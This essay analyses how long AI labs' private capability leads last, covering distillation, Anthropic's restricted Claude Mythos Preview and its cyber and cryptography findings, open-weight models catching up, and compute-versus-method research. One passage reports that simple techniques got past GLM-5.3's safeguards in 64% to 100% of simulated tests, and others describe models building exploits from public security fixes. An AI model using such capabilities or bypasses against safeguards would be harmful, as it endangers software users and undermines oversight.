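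A lab that keeps its model private also keeps to itself the benefit of training other models on its outputs. Labs use unreleased models to produce training data for the models they sell, and the newly trained models sometimes outperform the ones that produced the data. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had trained it so well on Opus's outputs. An insider with a strong private model can use it to train smaller models, then run many more copies on the same chips.

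The group would still have to protect its records. A dataset the size of the one DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 takes up about 25 gigabytes as plain text, so an employee could copy that much of a private model's reasoning onto a memory stick and leave with it. A company that depends on selling access would also lose revenue by keeping its model private. Once a competitor has copied a capability and published the weights, anyone can distill it again from the copy, as CNAS warns, and the original lab can no longer stop them.

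## Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptography findings: capabilities kept from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to organisations that would use it for defence, because it considered the model too good at breaking into software to sell to the public. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In both cases a few people had AI that others could not use, and enough time has passed since the first to see how soon others caught up.

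Anthropic's defensive programme, Project Glasswing, launched with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to the model. In June Anthropic began adding about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners used the model through cloud services, which gave them its answers but not its weights. Google was a launch partner, so at least one of Anthropic's main competitors could use the model from the start.

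The US government also influenced who had access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that customers temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, the successor released in June. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software, such as a line of code that can corrupt a computer's memory, and then build an exploit, which is an input that uses the flaw to steal data or take control. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills.

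The evidence is much better for exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about three months ahead.

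Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

The numbers for finding flaws look as dramatic but are harder to interpret. Anthropic said that by the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, so they were also searching much harder than before. With the same budget, an older model might have found many of the same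 flaws.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious, which still saves experts a lot of time.

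### How soon others caught up

Epoch AI has kept its cyber index up to date. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give these scores as of October and warn that some rest on only a few tests.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March | 157 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August | 160 |
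| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 171 |

OpenAI had clearly passed Mythos Preview after about five months, with GPT-6 Astra, and may have done so after only eleven weeks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, and Mythos 5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview. The June result is weaker evidence because several popular cyber tests had become too easy to separate the best models. OpenAI also planned at first to limit Astra's most powerful cyber functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

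The date Google caught up is harder to establish. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and released it to the public on 13 October. The model scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It probably has comparable cyber skills, but a general score can't confirm that.

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public got most of the model's capabilities but not unrestricted use of its hacking skills.

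Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After that, anyone could download the model and run it without asking permission.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, states that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger, but an experiment by Epoch AI supports its view of what GLM-5.3 can do. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model security fixes for six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla,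 Firefox's maker, publishes the code for such fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked out the original flaws and built exploits that could steal passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in compute.

This was easier than finding the flaws from scratch, because the model could tell from the fixes where to look. It also means that when defenders publish a fix for a flaw found by a private model, they can give away part of what the model found, since an attacker with a weaker model can work backwards from the fix.

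On 16 October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Like Raschka's general lag, this one depends on when it is measured. Mythos Preview was the first model on the index to pass GLM-5.3's score of 160, and 129 days later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Adding two weeks for the release of the weights gives a lag of a little under five months. By 16 October, the lag had grown to 192 days, or just over six months.

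AISI's tests suggest that the lag has been shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by six to ten months. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but GLM-5.3 repeated most of it within about two months.

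### A larger model or better training?

Anthropic's early lead could have come from a larger model, a better training method or both. Only the part that came from the method would have been cheap for a rival to copy.

Mythos Preview's price suggests that it was a large model, since larger models generally cost more to run. claudefa.st's *Claude Mythos*, a page on an unofficial website, lists the price as $125 per million output tokens, five times that of Claude Opus 4.8, and places the model in a tier above Opus. But the price also includes profit, which may have been high because Anthropic's customers could not get the same thing elsewhere. Price is an even worse guide to training compute, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size.

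Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, also attributes much of the jump to size. He argues that Mythos Preview does not break the trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build bigger models. If he is right, a rival would have needed additional chips more than secret methods.

But size can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of Mythos Preview performed differently. Epoch AI reports that an early checkpoint, a copy saved during development, was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber tests. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters, so further training probably produced most of the lead over GPT-5.5. Anthropic could have used a secret method or just more reinforcement learning of a publicly known kind.

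GLM-5.3 provides better evidence of what training can do without a larger model. VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* reports that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through much more post-training. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the earlier model's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Z.ai then had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and two months after GLM-5.2 came out, GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview.

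Hacking suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check whether an exploit works. GLM-5.3 is also fairly small. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it at 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.

US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5, which scores slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on the cyber index, so Z.ai may have had help from that model. But it had no authorised access to Mythos Preview and came close to matching it within about four months. Anthropic may have reached this level first because its model was larger, but by August a much smaller model with a good base and the right practice could get most of the way there.

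### Costly to train, cheap to use

A lab may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model that can then do something remarkable for very little money. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes such a case. An Anthropic researcher used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review.

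HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice could exploit it. They did not know whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry of this kind that an attacker could find until Mythos Preview found one.

The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain the security its designers had intended, which removes much of its appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real system at risk.

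The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

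A second project, on the widely used cipher AES, cost about the same. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its strength. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by 200 to 800 times, although the attack is still completely impractical. The model at first refused the task as impossible. A researcher, also not a cryptography expert, told it to look for new ideas, and it produced about a billion tokens of output over the following days. At $125 per million tokens, that output would cost $125,000, consistent with Anthropic's rough figure.

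Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK result was easier to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. The post adds that even a computer-checked proof often needs a human expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. A small group of insiders without specialists would therefore do best with problems where success is obvious, such as breaking into a computer.

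The HAWK attack cost $100,000, far less than training a frontier model. Nevo cites an estimate that even GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, enough for 780 such projects. At $2 per chip-hour, $100,000 rents about 830 chips for 60 hours. If Anthropic's prices include a profit, the work took fewer chips.

Someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights could have rented enough chips to do the same cryptography work, but a small rival that learned only the training methods would first have had to pay to train a model.

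The lab would still have an advantage in using the model on many targets at once. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered its partners would pay for 1,000 projects the size of the HAWK attack. But this advantage matters less for simpler work, which can be very cheap. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack on a network. At the developers' advertised prices, such a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others.

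### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are potentially much more serious, because they affect cryptography that people rely on now. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found them separately in recent months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers can't remove them by fixing a bug. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the findings did not affect the newest US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

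They had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to switch to the new standards immediately, and eight technology companies supported the call. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the agency did not specify which systems were affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. Someone who knew about the discoveries in advance could have made a lot of money by trading, without breaking any encryption.

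If the two labs found the same weakness, keeping it secret would not have protected either lab's lead over the other. If they found different ones, each may still know something the other doesn't, but both had models capable of such discoveries. It is unclear from the statement which happened. The companies are also withholding the exact dates, so the second lab could have been days or months behind the first.

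Even if the labs worked separately, Anthropic's publications may have influenced OpenAI. In July Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK, including its cost and how the copies of the model worked together. It had also released, with academic partners, a set of ciphers for testing other models. Anyone at OpenAI who read the HAWK paper would have known that current models could do original cryptographic research for about $100,000. OpenAI may have been doing such research already, but if not, it now had a good reason to start.

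The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She may be right, but OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor test of her claim because both spend billions of dollars a year on compute and both had unreleased models that outsiders could not use. Their separate discoveries are good evidence that one leading lab can't count on being the only one to reach a capability, but they are not evidence that a university, a small company or a lab with a tenth of the chips could do the same.

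Rivals now know that the weaknesses are mathematical and affect cryptography that people use today, but not the new US standards. These hints could help a rival narrow its search, but they are of little use without a strong enough model.

A leak of the attack itself would be much more useful, because people who know how an attack works don't need the model that found it. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. How much others could do with a leaked attack depends on how much compute it takes to carry out, which the companies have not disclosed. Others might be able to carry out an attack immediately if it needs little compute, but only governments and companies with enough chips could carry out one that needs a great deal.

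If open-weight models take six to seven months to catch up here too, and the labs made their discoveries in the autumn of 2026, outsiders might be able to repeat them with a downloaded model in the spring or summer of 2027. It could well be later, because Epoch AI measures the lag from a closed model's release, and these models had not been released. Its cyber index also mostly measures exploit-building, and skill in mathematical cryptography may spread more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

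## Anthropic's training figures and the MIT study of 809 models

It was hard to tell how much of Anthropic's lead with Claude Mythos Preview came from a larger model and how much from better training. Two accounts from 2026 seem to conflict on that question for the industry as a whole. In February, researchers at MIT concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. A rival that learned a lab's methods but lacked its chips would still be far behind if the MIT researchers are right, but could erase most of the lab's lead if Kaplan is.

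### Compute, shared progress and secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores for 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores are from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with a correction for lucky guesses. The researchers fitted this equation:

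ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, and C is its training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term is the same for all models from the same months, so it captures progress that the whole field shared. The developer term captures the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, a company's lasting advantage over small developers with the same compute. The remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

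Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 turns it into powers of ten of compute. The period effect for late 2024 and early 2025, for example, was 0.69 higher than for the first year of the data:

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first year therefore needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

| Source of difference | Size |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the best model, first period to last | about 5,000x |
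| Shared progress, first period to last | 7.5x |
| Most efficient developer against small developers | 61x |
| One developer's models, 90th percentile against 10th | 41x |

Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to see what drove the frontier. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, enough on its own to account for the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. (The figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

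Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored about 17% with 10^23.1 operations, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18% with a fiftieth of that compute. Shared progress and secret sauce contributed about equally to the reduction. But this comparison exaggerates what a clever small developer can do alone. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling that model into the smaller one, and the compute figure leaves out the larger model's training. Microsoft, whose estimated advantage of 60.5x is almost as large as Nvidia's, trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible ingredients of secret sauce, but disclosing a training method doesn't give rivals the teacher model it uses.

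The study provides little information about secrets at the labs where an insider would matter most. The same conversion gives OpenAI an advantage of about 10x over small developers and Anthropic about 9x, but the standard errors are so large that OpenAI's true figure could be anywhere from 0.2x to several hundred x.

The equation's developer term also treats each lab's advantage as constant over two and a half years, so the effect of a secret technique that one lab had for only half a year would mostly end up in the remainder, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. The remainder accounts for 47% of the variation among all 809 models, compared with 32% for compute and 14% for developers. Some of it must come from luck or from models that their makers tuned for other subjects, but nobody can tell from these data how much comes from secret techniques.

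The compute figures for the biggest closed models are guesses, because the companies don't publish them. For GPT-4.5, the researchers used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 operations. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1 but still explain most of the rise, and GPT-4.5 would look much less wasteful. Compute also stayed dominant when the researchers dropped all the estimates from that source, and when they replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of hard maths problems.

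### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's evidence concerns individual models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, measured on OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. He wanted labs to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve and warned that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

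The table gives Kaplan's main examples. The index in the third column is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The last column comes from Ho and colleagues, who put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty on that scale scores 50% on the test.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
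| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | about the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 ("3.6") | | 133 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 2.22 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so losses can be compared only within each company. Anthropic improved Sonnet by 0.41 on the last scale in eight months, with hardly any change in loss. The best models in the world were improving by about 0.55 a year, so Sonnet gained roughly nine months of frontier progress, apparently from post-training. Some of the gain came from giving the model more time to think, since Sonnet 3.7 could use up to 64,000 tokens of thinking for its score.

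GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, was close to an experiment in using more compute without the best post-training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* presents it as a step in unsupervised learning (here, pretraining) and treats reasoning as a separate line of work that had produced o1. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, warned users that the model "won't crush benchmarks". It predicted text much better than GPT-4o and was more capable, but o1 beat it despite having the same loss as GPT-4o. The smaller and cheaper reasoning model o1-mini also beat GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale.

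OpenAI's safety assessment also rated GPT-4.5 less dangerous than its reasoning models, according to *On GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.5 was rated "low" for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously, after the reasoning models had been rated "medium". An insider with the biggest pretrained model in the world, but not the method for teaching it to reason, would have been worse equipped for hacking than a customer who paid for o1.

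The extra pretraining could still have been valuable to someone who had the method. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-5.5 came out 14 months later and was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. OpenAI may have built the two on quite different base models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests GPT-4.5 had a lot of potential that its post-training didn't bring out.

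These results also change how to read the MIT figure for the frontier. GPT-4.5 was the best model in the final period only because Mertens and colleagues left out o1 and nine other reasoning models. They had good reason to, since they couldn't measure the compute such models use while answering. When they put the ten back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

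### What 10^26 operations would cost a rival

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some used far less (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This count includes both pretraining and post-training. The scale is little changed from the year before. In March 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

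A run of that size is expensive, but a large company can easily afford it. One H100 can do about 4 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10^26 operations take 2.5 million chip-days, or $120 million at $2 per chip-hour. SpaceXAI, which had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, could do it in about four days if it could use every chip at once. DeepSeek would have found it much harder. Pretraining its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth as many, based on the published sizes of the model and its training text.

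If a competing frontier lab learned everything Anthropic knows about training one of these models, the compute for the final run would hardly delay it. The data and practice tasks might, and so might getting an unfamiliar training recipe to run.

Kaplan said "most" models, however, and the exceptions may be the models that matter. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a December 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable could each have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting Anthropic's statement. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods available later in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. If so, a developer with those methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match its successors. Nesov is an outsider, though, and had previously overestimated how much compute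 the Opus models used.

The discussion began with a worry about publishing methods. Under Plan A, a proposed international agreement, developers would share their algorithmic advances openly, on the theory that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. The user backslashN argues that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. How soon depends on the capability. Whether a method is safe to disclose depends on how much compute it still requires, and Anthropic's figures have lowered the compute estimates for most of its models.

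McCandlish also argued that a law covering only models above 10^26 operations would miss some strong ones, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25. He said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Companies like to call themselves efficient, but Anthropic was also arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

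Anthropic still needs its chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, where labs use it mainly for experiments.

### Why the two accounts fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from how much compute grew in each period. The compute behind the best model in the MIT data grew 5,000-fold, so it was bound to explain a lot. Most of Anthropic's models were still below 10^26 operations nearly two years after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so compute grew too slowly to explain their rapid progress, however important it is.

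The pace and sources of progress also shifted. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues' data end less than a year later and exclude the models responsible for the acceleration. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing from OpenAI's loss curve that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

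Then pretraining began to improve again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-4.5's 0.028 advantage over GPT-4o equalled 15 months of progress at the old rate but only about two months at the new one. Larger runs, better methods or both could explain the faster fall, though it may be partly an artefact. Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

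Anthropic may have sped up later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code, but nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same jump from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier. If so, a well-funded frontier lab needed most of 2025 to get the full benefit of a method that DeepSeek had published in January. This is only a plausible reading, because the trend lines rest on few models.

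The two accounts also divide the credit differently, and there is no single correct way to divide it when a method works better at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives invented figures for a mixture-of-experts design that multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. A lab that adopted the design and also grew from the smaller budget to the larger would raise its effective compute 400,000-fold.

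| Order of the calculation | Credit to the method | Credit to compute | Method's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method first, then compute | 1.1x | 364,000x | 1% |
| Compute first, then method | 4x | 100,000x | 11% |

The lab's total progress is the same either way, and the choice of scale matters much less over shorter periods. In another of Davidson's examples, a lab triples its compute in a year, and its new methods are worth about 3.3x at the new scale and 2.5x at the old one. A lab looking back over a year can therefore say fairly clearly what its methods contributed, but an outsider comparing models 5,000-fold apart in compute can't.

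Mertens and colleagues' equation gives every model in a period the same benefit from shared progress, whatever its size. If new methods helped large models more, some of that help would count as an effect of compute. They checked whether compute had become more valuable over time, as it should if such methods were spreading, and found no significant change. But nearly everyone was already using the Transformer by late 2022, so its extra benefit to larger models was counted as part of the value of compute from the start.

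Some methods mainly let a lab use more chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that this was the main contribution of better model designs. As a training run gets larger, the updates can grow out of control, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. A lab that has secretly solved those problems can train a model 100 times larger, and the improvement will be attributed to compute in a statistical comparison. A rival with the same chips but without the solutions would fail to train that model. So the finding that compute explains 88% of GPT-4.5's performance doesn't mean that anybody with enough money could have reached 88% of that performance.

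The MIT results suggest that a leaked recipe wouldn't bring small developers to the frontier. Other frontier labs have similar amounts of compute, so a leak would help them most, as a leak of the Transformer would have.

### Threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold a year

If nothing leaks, an insider's lead lasts until rivals improve their own methods enough to catch up. Estimates of how fast that happens differ by a factor of 20, mostly because they measure different things. The last column shows how long a rival with a fixed amount of compute would take to reach the level of a lab that is now 30x ahead.

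| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to make up 30x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Pretraining only | 3x | 3.1 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, without reasoning models | about 3.4x | 2.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a level of capability across many tests | 6x | 1.9 years |
| MIRI | Cheapest model yet to reach a given level | 16x to 60x | 10 to 15 months |

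The 3.4x is the average yearly growth implied by the 7.5x increase over the roughly 20 months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. The equation puts all of that growth before mid-2024, which is hard to believe and probably reflects which models happened to be in the data.

MIRI's figure is for catching up to a level of capability that earlier models have already reached. For scores from low to high on the Artificial Analysis index, the essay identifies the models that set successive records for reaching each score with the least training compute, then measures how quickly the requirement fell. The weighted average is about 60x a year and the median is 16x, with results for individual scores ranging from 2x to about 30,000x. The essay's forecast for the following year is 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

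One critic objected that wasteful large models had inflated the result. If a developer makes up for poor methods with huge amounts of compute, as many people think Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B and xAI with Grok 3, the next company to match its model will look very efficient. We would learn little from that comparison about catching up with OpenAI or Anthropic. When the essay's author removed both models, the average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that these models weren't the main cause, but still thought the method unreliable because neighbouring scores shouldn't differ so much.

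Other biases are harder to remove. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. The critic still agreed that 3x is too low for catching up, and expected a roughly 13-fold fall in the year to September 2026 by the essay's measure.

Catching up is faster than the progress of the field because followers benefit from the leader's announcements, publications and outputs. If a lab told nobody about its model, its rivals would lose most of this help and would probably progress at a rate closer to Ho and colleagues' 6x. Labs that sell their models should expect rivals to catch up at the faster rate.

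### Do compute leads last?

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. Two papers from the same MIT group raise the possibility that better access won't be enough in the long run either, because each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a scaling law like the Chinchilla team's:

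loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155

They compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.57-fold each year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) and the leader's grows 14-fold. The formula gives the following results for a starting budget of 10^20 operations.

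| Years | Leader's spending against the meek developer's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6x | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45x | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000x | 0.09 |
| 15 | 195 million x | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years and then narrows, even though the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. Both models' losses are approaching the same floor of 1.7, and the leader has less left to gain because it is closer. With an older scaling law in which loss falls more slowly, the gap peaks after about ten years.

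A small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in what models can do. Some tasks, such as breaking into a company's network, have several steps that must all succeed. *Meek Models* finds that the leader's advantage on such tasks lasts longer as the number of steps grows. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%, the first will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time and the second 12%.

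The argument also applies best to models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that aren't in the text, and *Meek Models* says it is unclear whether the conclusion holds for these methods. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, so a theory about loss would wrongly predict that they have nearly the same ability. The formula doesn't show whether a compute lead used for reinforcement learning would last longer than one used for pretraining or fade just as quickly.

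The data available in 2025 were mixed. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed quickly. But when the researchers grouped models by number of parameters, as a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. People who only need to run a model can benefit much sooner than people who have to train one, provided that someone gives them access to a model.

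*Meek Models* also assumes that everybody gets the new methods, and even its 2026 sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, depends on some of them continuing to spread. A leader that keeps its methods secret could make that assumption false. If the meek developer gets better chips but no better methods, its effective compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, and the gap peaks at 0.55 after 5.8 years instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years.

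If the leader's methods leak after three years of complete secrecy, the meek developer's $1,000 immediately goes 22 times further (2.8³), and the difference in loss falls by more than half, from 0.48 to 0.20. The remaining difference comes from the leader's 45-fold advantage in spending, and on this model it will start to shrink a few months later.

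## Automated AI research inside the labs: new secrets that take compute to find

A leak gives rivals the methods a lab has at the time. A lab that keeps finding new methods will be ahead again a few months later, and the leading labs now use their own AI to help find them. The best argument that insiders could keep a lead through secrecy alone is that, if they control the model that does the research, they can soon find better methods even after all their current ones leak.

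Suppose two labs start with equal chips and methods. The slower lab's methods improve sixfold a year, as in Ho and colleagues' estimate. The faster lab has a better research model and improves twice as fast, so its methods improve sixfold every six months, or 36-fold a year. After six months it is about 2.4 times ahead (6 / √6). If everything then leaks, the slower lab catches up, but six months later the faster lab is 2.4 times ahead again. If its secrets leak every month, its lead never gets above 1.2x. A stream of new secrets is therefore worth most to a lab that improves much faster than its rivals and can keep each secret for a long time.

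### METR's estimate for Anthropic

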